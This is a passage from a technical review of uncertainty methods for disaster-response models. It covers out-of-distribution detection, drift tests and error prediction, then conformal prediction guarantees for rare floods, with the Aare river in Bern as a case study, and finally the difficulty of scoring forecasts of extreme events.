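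Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of an image classifier, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. The fit to the familiar data got worse, but OOD detection steadily improved. Zhang and Wischik defend the likelihood ratio as the principled score, but using it requires choosing a distribution to represent unfamiliar inputs before seeing any.

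### AUROC and miss rates

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. If three unfamiliar images score 9, 7 and 4 and three familiar images score 6, 3 and 2, the unfamiliar image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

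AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a response team works with one. Many papers therefore also report the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The usual name is FPR95, for "false positive rate", because "familiar" is treated as the positive class.

Most controlled tests use ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, as the familiar data and photographs of other things as the unfamiliar data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 21 detectors on 14 earlier collections of unfamiliar photographs and a new one. The researchers built the new collection by searching ImageNet itself, where they found 655 mislabelled pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. For six of the collections, the table gives the best result from any detector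 using the features and scores of one strong classifier.

| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Detectors work very well when the unfamiliar images are obviously different, but they miss most of the images that people had once mistaken for a familiar category. The last two rows have almost the same AUROC, but their miss rates differ by 17 points, so a team can't judge from AUROC alone how many unfamiliar images a detector will miss. The table also somewhat overstates the performance a user can expect, because it shows the best detector for each collection, while a user has to pick one in advance.

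Detectors have done worse in tests on flood images. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) reports tests on satellite images from Germany and Louisiana, with images from before a flood as the familiar data. One detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each image, and its score was the rebuilding error. Its AUROC was well under 0.5, so it tended to score flooded scenes as more familiar than dry ones. Smooth water may have been easier to rebuild than streets and fields. Detectors based on classifiers did better but still missed many flooded images.

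### Rare and widespread unfamiliar images

AUROC and miss rates take no account of how common unfamiliar inputs are, yet a flag's meaning depends heavily on it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 familiar images. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right. In general, if r is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

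(r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. The example's 95% detection rate is also optimistic. With the 65% miss rate from the last row of the table, the detector would catch 35 OOD images, and fewer than 7% of its flags would be correct.

Whether a precision of 16% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged images. If an analyst reviews them, the detector has reduced the number of images to check from 10,000 to 590, and a flagged image is 16 times as likely to be unfamiliar as one picked at random. If the software discards them, it loses 495 familiar images to remove 95 unfamiliar ones.

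Now suppose a new kind of disaster reverses the proportions, so that 99% of the 10,000 images are OOD. The same detector flags 9,405 of them and five familiar images, so more than 99.9% of the flagged images are OOD. But the analyst now has 9,410 images to check. If the damage model still grades 70% of the unfamiliar buildings correctly, most of the flagged predictions are correct, and the analyst can't tell from the flags which ones are wrong.

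*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) describes a detector that scores satellite images from 0 (familiar) to 1 (out-of-distribution). In an example using building-damage images from the *xBD* dataset, Hurricane Matthew was the familiar event and an earthquake in Mexico was the unfamiliar one. Five hurricane images scored between 0.00 and 0.05, and five earthquake images scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The scores separate the two events almost perfectly, though the sample is small. Because the earthquake scores are all so close to 1, they are of little use for ranking those images by risk.

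### Monitors that test a whole batch

When a whole event is unfamiliar, a monitor can check for drift, a change in the overall distribution of inputs. It uses a two-sample test to compare a batch of new images with a reference set of familiar ones. The test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, looks at one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative shares. If 30% of reference images have a value below 2 but 70% of the new images do, the gap at that point is 0.4. The monitor raises an alarm if a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting shifted data, and two-sample tests worked best when a pretrained classifier first reduced each image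 to a short list of numbers.

Batches make small shifts easier to detect because averaging reduces random variation. If a new camera shifts one feature by half a standard deviation, a detector using that feature on single images would have an AUROC of only 0.64. The feature's average over 64 images varies only an eighth as much, so the same shift amounts to four standard errors, which chance almost never produces.

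A batch-level alarm doesn't identify which images are unfamiliar. A batch test would also probably miss the 1% case above, since a batch of 64 would usually contain at most one OOD image. A monitoring system therefore needs to detect both unfamiliar single inputs and shifts in the data as a whole, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends.

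Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared the two approaches on aerial photographs, with a view to using drones in disaster response and search and rescue. They trained three classifiers to recognise scene types in one collection of photographs, then tested them on two others. They used only the scene types that the collections shared, so the shift was in places, cameras and image quality. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections.

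Six detectors that score one image at a time had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on that collection. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group of images correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other group. Batch monitors detected the shift more reliably, and most improved as the batch grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov that adds up the gaps along the whole curve, did well even with 16 images. A monitor based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, seldom detected the shift in small batches.

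The detection rate counts only batches made up entirely of shifted images, so it does not measure how often the monitors would raise false alarms on familiar ones. False alarms could be common on a real flight because two-sample tests treat the images as independent, but 16 consecutive frames of one street look much alike and could differ from the reference set even in a town well represented in the training data.

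The single-image detectors took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds of computing time per image. The Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC and was also the slowest. Almansour and Tonguz measured these times on a data-centre graphics card, not aboard a drone, and left out running the classifier, loading the data and, for the monitors, collecting the batch. Collecting the batch could easily take longest, since a drone that takes a picture every two seconds needs 32 seconds to gather 16 images and more than two minutes to gather 64.

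The small classifier was still right on 84% of the unfamiliar photographs. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged all of these photographs, so a team that discarded every flagged prediction would have lost about five correct labels for each wrong one it avoided.

### The case against detectors built on classifiers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on familiar categories. Training teaches the classifier to tell those categories apart, but does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Detectors that use its features measure how unusual those features are, while detectors that use its probabilities measure how unsure it is about which familiar label to choose. Neither is the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

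In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs. Because the network had only needed to tell cats from vehicles, it had learned features that were almost the same for dogs as for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Detection could fail in the same way for a damage model trained only on hurricanes, if an unfamiliar kind of wreckage shares the features the model uses to recognise torn roofs.

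Li and colleagues ran an oracle test on four networks trained on ImageNet to find out how much of the problem lies in the features. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested on new images from the same sources. No real detector has these labels. On the harder collections, even the oracle confused some unfamiliar images with familiar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features. Still, any detector working without labelled examples is unlikely to beat the oracle.

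The gap between the oracle and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has a different cause. Most feature directions are irrelevant to a given kind of unfamiliar image and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, which they chose by looking at the unfamiliar images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one collection of images made detection worse on others, so a team would need to know what images from the next disaster will look like to choose the right directions.

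Detectors based on probabilities mistook familiar images for unfamiliar ones and vice versa. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, which makes the classifier unsure even though the photographs are familiar. Probability-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, got probabilities as confident as those for familiar images. Across 14 networks, probability-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

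Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies. Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data about cats and trucks, it would vanish even though dogs would be as unfamiliar as before. In an experiment with three categories, adding training data made a Bayesian detector worse. Larger networks pretrained on more images have better features, but the improvement is slow. On one hard collection, even the oracle had more than 5% error with the largest network they tested.

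Another remedy is to show the model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a set of outside images, it got better at flagging most new categories, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. In disaster mapping, that loss would outweigh the gain, because a new satellite or a hazy sky is much more common than an object nobody has labelled before. Li and colleagues also tried adding a category for "anything else". A classifier trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

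Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to tell familiar images from those in several unfamiliar collections. Its AUROC averaged 0.989 on new images from a collection it had been fitted on, but fell to 0.917 when they left that whole collection out of the fitting. With smaller classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needs no unfamiliar examples. Much of the detector's apparent skill came from recognising particular collections. A detector fitted on past floods and earthquakes could likewise learn to recognise those events, so a fair test would leave one of them out of the fitting entirely.

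### Replies

Some reported failures come from mistakes in building the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, for a detector tested on scanned documents. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar document type, but memos were in both the model's training data and the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. Scoring them as familiar was therefore correct, but it lowered the AUROC. After Balachandran retrained the models without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

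Balachandran presents this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, which the evidence does little to weaken. A check for the same mistake flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of test datasets, and Balachandran attributes that case to real difficulty. After the errors were removed, a classifier with access to the correct answers separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 in 19 settings. This shows that the network contained the necessary information, but no detector without those answers matched the classifier's performance.

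Rozumnyi and colleagues report more hopeful results for models that match images with text. These models learn from many captioned pictures, so they are not limited to features that separate a few categories. A user can give the model the names of the familiar categories and a list of outside names, then flag an image if the outside names account for too much of its total similarity to the names. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures, the best such model missed 72% when it had only the familiar names. Adding outside names that a language model had suggested for each category cut this to 51%, and adding the true names of the pictured objects instead cut it to 6%.

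The last figure is another oracle result, since no detector has the true names in advance. It suggests that, in large enough models, the features are no longer the main obstacle. The remaining problem is knowing what to look for, as Li and colleagues found with feature directions. Disaster agencies could supply some of that knowledge by listing mudslides, volcanic ash, collapsed snow-covered roofs and many other things that a model trained on hurricanes has never seen. The list would help only with things that someone had thought of, and nobody in these tests tried such a list on satellite images, where the names may match the pictures less well.

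### Predicting errors instead

Another approach is to predict which answers are wrong instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued for this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), before Li and colleagues did. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and hold that a safety monitor should reject everything outside that scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same target, partly because it is easier to define. If someone gradually brightens a photograph, there is no natural point at which it becomes out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues found that a classifier of small photographs was right on 94% of the originals, 80% after moderate brightening and 38% after severe brightening. With labelled images, anyone can check whether an answer is wrong at any of those levels.

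Guérin and colleagues also used the known origin of each image to calculate how well a perfect OOD detector would do. Their 54 tests combined familiar images with images of new objects, degraded images, or images altered to fool the model. In most tests with new objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also makes mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on degraded images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

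The 7% depends on the mix of images and can be much higher when unfamiliar ones are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD, suppose the model is right on 90% of the familiar images and wrong on all the unfamiliar ones. It makes 990 errors on familiar images and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only about 9% of its errors.

The best method can also change with the goal. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examines ultrasound scans of fetuses, where the main model identifies which part of the body a scan shows. The best signal that a scan came from another hospital was the uncertainty of a second network trained to recognise the make of scanner. But this was worse than the main model's own uncertainty for deciding when to withhold a prediction. A scan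 from an unfamiliar machine may look different and still be easy to classify. Wong and colleagues conclude that OOD detection suits systems that decide when to retrain a model, while error prediction suits systems that decide which cases to send to a doctor. Disaster-mapping teams must decide both whether to label new buildings and retrain, and which buildings an analyst should check in the meantime.

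Shin and Kim report that the plain maximum softmax probability is consistently better at finding a classifier's mistakes than scores based on features, which often do better at OOD detection. But it reduces all the features to one number, so in a network with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave it almost unchanged. They therefore add a second score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of training images that the model correctly placed in the same category, leaving out the main directions that the probabilities already reflect.

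They set the balance between the two scores using only familiar images. The combination matched or improved on the maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 tests on shifted photographs and was negligibly worse in the other three. It helped most on naturally unusual photographs and least when the probabilities already ranked errors well. In two versions of the same network, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Adding such a score does little harm, but it is unlikely to turn a poor ranking of errors into a good one.

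A system can also flag both unfamiliar inputs and likely misclassifications. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each input two scores with separate thresholds, and accept a prediction only if the input looks familiar and the model is confident enough in its label. Two scores clearly outperformed one when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs, but only slightly when they were similar. The comparison favours two scores because it uses the thresholds that work best on the test images, and with those thresholds two scores always do at least as well as either one alone. A response team would have to set both thresholds before the disaster, using images from earlier ones.

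## What can be guaranteed about very rare outcomes

Among the standard methods, only conformal prediction has a coverage guarantee, which holds as long as the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. But covering rarer outcomes requires more calibration data, and few rivers have long enough records to cover the worst floods.

### How much data a high target needs

With n calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of α, split conformal prediction gives a finite range only if

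α ≥ 1/(n + 1)

Conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to give a finite range at 99.99% confidence (α = 0.0001). Collecting that many takes about 27 years at one case per day. With fewer cases, the range is infinite, so it always contains the true value but is useless to a forecaster.

To guarantee that the river leaves the daily range only once in a given number of years, the town needs about that many years of calibration data. It can't use the same years to train the model. If it splits its 40 years of readings in half, the strongest guarantee it can get is about one miss in 20 years, but flood planners commonly work with the 100-year flood.

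A calibration set of the minimum size gives an unstable range, because the width depends entirely on the largest error in the set. With 9,999 days and a 99.99% target, Pasche and colleagues' formula for how coverage varies between calibration sets implies that about one set in seven gives a range that misses more than twice as often as intended.

Flood warnings depend mostly on the upper end of the range, but an ordinary 90% range limits only the total share of misses, all of which could be days when the river rose above it. Methods that calibrate the two ends separately give each its own guarantee. In the simulations of *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026), separate calibration kept the misses in each tail much closer to their targets than the standard method did, especially when the data were skewed or had heavy tails. It also needs more data. *Geometry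 of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* (Wang, 2026) shows that a finite range then requires a total miss rate α of at least 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration days, so a 99.99% range takes 19,999 days, or about 55 years. A town concerned only with high water can use a range with no lower limit, which needs only 9,999 days.

No other method can avoid the problem without further assumptions. Suppose the town has 1,000 calibration days and wants 99.99% coverage. Suppose also that a dam gate upstream fails on average once in 5,000 days and releases an enormous surge, but nobody knows this. About 82% of 1,000-day records contain no failure, and they look exactly like records from a river with a sound gate. A method that predicts a finite range from such a record must predict the same range whether or not the gate is faulty, and a large enough surge will exceed it.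 The town would then miss on at least 0.82 × 1/5,000 of days, or 0.016%, which is more than the 0.01% it allowed. Only an infinite range keeps the guarantee for every possible river.

### Average and input-specific coverage

Even with enough data, the conformal guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage on average could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Input-specific coverage, or conditional coverage, would require 95% coverage for each patient, given that patient's age, symptoms and family history. For the town, it would mean 90% coverage on an evening of record rain as well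 as over the whole year.

Barber and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that no method can guarantee input-specific coverage for every distribution unless its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input. Measurements such as rainfall and soil wetness almost never repeat exactly, so the town has no past outcomes for tonight's exact combination from which to work out a range. Evenings with similar inputs help only if similar inputs lead to similar floods, which is an assumption about the river. The proofs do not cover inputs that do recur exactly, such as whether a floodgate is open or closed.

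A weaker goal is to guarantee coverage for every group of cases above a certain size. The obvious way is to raise the average coverage. If a group makes up a share δ of all cases and the average miss rate is at most α × δ, the group's miss rate can't exceed α, even if every miss falls within it. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients, the doctor would need ranges with 99.5% average coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce much shorter ranges on average. If the town wants 90% coverage in every group that contains at least one day in 1,000, it needs 99.99% average coverage, which again requires 9,999 calibration days.

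The guarantee needs less data if the user names the groups in advance. For example, the town can calibrate only on evenings with more than 80 millimetres of rain. In the 1/(n + 1) limit, n is then the number of those evenings in the calibration set. If there are three, the highest coverage the town can guarantee for such evenings is 75%.

Coverage can be much lower where the danger is greatest than it is on average. In *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) calibrated a flash-flood model for Himachal Pradesh, a state in the Indian Himalaya, on 2,968 places from earlier years. They tested it on 2,973 places from the 2023 monsoon season, when floods killed more than 400 people. Average coverage was 82.9%, below the 90% target. It was 96.3% in places the model rated low-risk, but 45.3% in those rated high-risk and 59.3% in those rated very high-risk.

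Sharma and Sharma attribute the low coverage in dangerous places to errors in the flood labels, which come from seasonal radar images. Such errors could explain why the model does badly there. But if the calibration and test labels were equally unreliable, average coverage would still have been about 90%, so the shortfall probably also reflects differences between 2023 and earlier years. The low coverage also undermines their advice to invest first in very high-risk places with narrow uncertainty, because the ranges for very high-risk places were wrong about 40% of the time.

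### Reweighting for distribution shift

If the inputs in use follow a different distribution from those in the calibration set, weighted conformal prediction can restore average coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration error a weight equal to the likelihood ratio of its input:

w(x) = (probability density of x in use) / (probability density of x in the calibration data)

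The method then adds an infinite error, with the new case's weight, to stand in for that case's unknown error. Next, it finds the point below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. If the infinite error carries more than a share α of the total weight, the range is infinite.

Suppose 10 of the town's 1,000 calibration days were very wet, but a fifth of next season's days will be. Each wet day gets a weight of 20% / 1% = 20, and each other day gets 80% / 99%, or about 0.81. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 215, so the 1,000 days are equivalent to about 215 days without a shift. On a wet evening, the infinite error has 20/1,020 of the weight, or about 2%. The highest coverage with a finite range is then about 98%, compared with 99.9% without weights. This is why the weighted method usually returned infinite ranges under severe shift in the tests by Lawal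 and colleagues.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90% and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift, but 82.2% after they made some kinds of input more common in the test data. Coverage returned to 90.8% with the correct weights, and was 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted ones.

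The reweighting method relies on several assumptions that a disaster can break:

- The relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, which rules out cases such as a raised levee.
- Someone must know the likelihood ratio or estimate it from a large sample of new inputs. The first storm of a new kind does not provide such a sample.
- Every input that can occur in use must also have had some chance of occurring in the calibration data. Images from a new kind of satellite would fail this condition because the ratio has a zero in its denominator.

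Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take an approach that does not require the likelihood ratio. The user fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent days more weight than old ones. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i is the most that the probability of any event could change if calibration case i and the new case swapped places. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the swap could always be detected. On Australian electricity-use records, ordinary conformal ranges fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted ranges stayed close to that target.

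The bound is much less useful for rare outcomes. If every d_i is 0.01, a 90% range still covers at least 89% of cases, but a 99.99% range might cover only 98.99%, about 100 times as many misses as the user allowed. This is the worst case, and the actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. But users can't easily check, because estimating these distances is impractical without knowing both distributions (*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, 2025).

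### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Extreme conformal prediction, which Pasche, Lam and Engelke developed, produces finite ranges beyond the 1/(n + 1) limit by assuming that the largest errors follow a particular pattern. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For most well-known distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve. If S is an error and u is the threshold, then

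P(S > s | S > u) ≈ [1 + ξ (s − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, measures how far errors typically go beyond the threshold. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly larger errors become rarer. If ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy and very large errors remain fairly likely. If ξ is 0, the probability of larger errors falls exponentially. If ξ is below 0, errors have a maximum size.

Solving the formula for the error that only a share α of cases should exceed gives

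q = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/α)^ξ − 1]

where τ₀ is the share of calibration errors below the threshold.

For example, suppose the town records how far the river rose above the forecast on each of 1,000 calibration days. It sets the threshold at 0.40 metres, so that 95% of the errors fall below it, and fits the distribution to the 50 errors above it. The fit gives a scale of 0.10 metres and a shape of 0.1. For 99.99% coverage, the ratio (1 − τ₀)/α is 0.05/0.0001 = 500, and 500^0.1 is about 1.86. The allowance for error is therefore 0.40 + (0.10/0.1) × 0.86 = 1.26 metres. A forecast of 3.5 metres gets an upper limit of 4.76 metres, which is 0.24 metres below the top of the 5-metre embankment.

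The result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. If ξ were 0.3, the allowance would be 2.22 metres and the upper limit 5.72 metres, well above the embankment. With only 50 large errors, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.16, so either value is plausible.

Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for q instead of the best estimate. They split the allowed miss rate α into α₁ and α₂ so that (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) is at least 1 − α. For 99.99% coverage, each can be about 0.00005. The new error exceeds the true quantile at level 1 − α₁ with probability at most α₁, and the confidence interval misses that quantile with probability at most α₂. The new error therefore falls below the upper end with probability at least 99.99%, provided that the confidence interval is reliable.

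In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, ranges based on the best estimate alone covered too few outcomes when the calibration set was small and the target very high. Ranges based on the upper end of the interval usually reached the target, even when the underlying model was poor, but they were often wider than necessary at less extreme levels or when the errors had light tails. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 99.999%, the version that Pasche and colleagues recommend failed numerically in up to 85% of runs, so they fall back on the bootstrap, which refits the distribution to many random resamples of the errors.

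Extrapolation loses the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. The theory justifies the approximation only in the limit, as the calibration set grows and the threshold rises, and nobody can be sure how close a real calibration set is to that limit. Engelke and colleagues note that any guarantee beyond the range of the data needs extra assumptions, because the data contain no information there. For the town, the assumption is that the rarest errors continue the pattern of the 50 largest ones. This may be reasonable for increasingly heavy rain, but a failed dam gate would break the pattern.

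### A test on the Aare

Pasche and colleagues tested extreme conformal prediction on the Aare, which runs through Bern. Each model used the previous ten days of rainfall at six weather stations and flow at an upstream gauge to forecast an upper limit for the next day's average flow. They trained the models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated the limits on the next ten years, and tested them on the remaining 38 years, up to 1999.

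The Aare carries more water in late spring and summer, when snow melts and heavy rain is common, so errors in July are not exchangeable with errors in January. The researchers divided each year into 24 blocks of about 15 days and gave the most weight to calibration days in the same block as the forecast day. The weight declined to zero for days half a year away.

The coverage targets ranged from 80% to 99.99%. At the two highest targets, ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite ranges, even with 15 years of calibration data. At 99.9%, its ranges were infinite with five years of data or less, although 999 days would have been enough for finite ranges without the seasonal weights. At some targets just low enough to give finite ranges, those ranges covered fewer days than the models' uncorrected forecasts did.

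Extreme conformal prediction gave finite limits at every target. With ten years of calibration data, the river exceeded these limits no more often than intended with all five forecasting models. On 25 July 1973, the river rose above the uncorrected 99.99% limit of the best-fitting neural network but stayed below the corrected one. The corrected limits met their targets in almost all tests with three to 15 years of calibration data.

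The evidence is weaker at the highest target. A 99.99% limit should fail on about 1.4 days in 38 years. A limit that failed twice as often would still have about a 23% chance of failing no more than once, so the test can't distinguish well between a 99.99% limit and a 99.98% one. The study also covers only one river.

### The floods after 1999

Pasche and colleagues left out all observations after 1999 because of what they call a major distribution shift. *Hochwasserwahrscheinlichkeiten (Jahreshochwasser) Aare*, a flood statistics table from the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, lists the highest annual floods at Bern from 1918 to 2020. The top five all occurred between 1999 and 2015, so the test excluded at least four of them.

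If the 103 years were exchangeable, the five highest floods would fall within a single 17-year stretch less than 0.2% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence for a change, because the 17-year length was chosen after looking at the data. A second analysis also found a change. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression with an Application to Forecasting* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) estimated Bern's 100-year flood from data for 1930 to 1958, and the river exceeded that level several times from 1999 on.

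Nobody has identified the cause. BAFU's *Hochwasserstatistik Stationsbericht Aare* (2020) dates the change to about 1993, with a confidence interval from 1973 to 1997, and lists changes in climate, hydropower operation and the regulation of the lakes upstream as possible causes. If heavier rain caused the larger floods, the model's inputs would reflect it, and the learned relation between rain and flow might still hold. Pasche and Engelke give this as a reason to forecast from recent weather instead of a fixed 100-year level. If instead the operators of dams or lakes changed their practice, the same rain would produce a different flow, and weights based on the inputs could not correct the error.

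The Aare test therefore supports extreme conformal prediction for a river whose behaviour stays roughly constant. It does not show how limits calibrated in the 1950s would have performed during the August 2005 flood, which killed several people in Switzerland. Climate change makes it more likely that a river's behaviour will shift after calibration, and future storms may produce errors that no past calibration period contains.

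Using only recent data makes the calibration set more relevant but smaller. BAFU estimated the 100-year flood at Bern as 552 cubic metres per second from the annual floods of 1918 to 2015, with a 95% confidence interval from 496 to 608. The same method gave 631 from the floods of 1974 to 2015 alone, with an interval from 485 to 777, more than twice as wide. The highest danger level on BAFU's *Aare* page begins at 560 cubic metres per second, which is between the two estimates.

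BAFU fitted five versions of the model, including two that allowed for a jump in 1993, and all five underestimated some of the largest floods. The office draws no conclusion about future floods from any of them because it can't explain the change. It treats the statistics as one source among several, and considers worst-case scenarios for rain and flow, and knowledge of the river's catchment, essential to judging the risk.

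## Why a shortage of extreme events makes uncertainty hard to score

The test on the Aare covered 38 years and still could not distinguish a 99.99% limit from a 99.98% one. Most tests of disaster models involve far fewer events. Suppose a model gives a range for each of 10 floods, and all 10 ranges contain the true peak. If the model's true coverage is c, the chance of this happening is c^10, which is below 5% only if c is less than about 74%. At 95% confidence, a perfect record on 10 floods is therefore consistent with a true coverage as low as 74%.

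After n events without a miss, the lowest coverage still open is

c_min = 0.05^(1/n)

If a model's prediction intervals contain all three of a town's floods above 4 metres, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that their coverage is at least 37%. At the same confidence level, showing at least 90% coverage takes 29 independent events without a miss, 99% takes 299, and 99.99% takes 29,956. With one miss, showing 99% takes 473.

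If a method must cover every event to pass, a poor method can pass a small test by chance. A method with a true coverage of 80% has an 11% chance of covering all 10 floods. Large tests often reject good methods, because even a method with a true coverage of 99.9% has only a 74% chance of covering all 299 events.

### Many grid cells, one heatwave

Weather forecasts supply far more values to test, since each one covers the whole globe, but the values from a single extreme event are not independent. A week-long heatwave over France and Germany covers about 1,750 cells of a quarter-degree grid, so checking every cell twice a day gives nearly 25,000 values. One persistent area of high pressure causes all of them, so a forecast will be right or wrong almost everywhere depending on whether it places that area correctly.

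A standard formula converts m related values into an equivalent number of independent ones:

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the results for any two values. If ρ is 0.5, the 25,000 values carry as much information as two independent ones. A finer grid would add hardly any information.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, scored forecasts for land cells worldwide at 708 starting times in 2022. They calculated confidence intervals as if the scores were independent across space and time. They argue that scores at different places and times are much less dependent on each other than the weather is, because a good forecast already accounts for most of the shared pattern. Still, they expect that fully accounting for dependence would widen the intervals.

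A tester can avoid the problem by counting storms instead of cells. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* when they compared rainfall probabilities in two Texas river basins. They grouped 93 cases into 47 storm clusters and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole clusters, so a storm that hit both basins counted once.

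### The forecaster's dilemma

When data contain few disasters, scoring forecasters on the disasters alone can reward them for exaggerating the risk. Suppose a town records 1,000 evenings, of which 100 are stormy, and the river floods only after 20 of the stormy ones. A careful forecaster, who can't tell which storms will cause floods, gives a 20% chance of flooding on every stormy evening and 0% otherwise. An alarmist gives 100% every evening, and so scores better on the 20 evenings that lead to floods.

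The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood. Lower scores are better. On the 20 evenings before floods, the careful forecaster scores 0.64 and the alarmist scores a perfect 0. But over all 1,000 evenings, the careful forecaster averages 0.016 and the alarmist 0.98.

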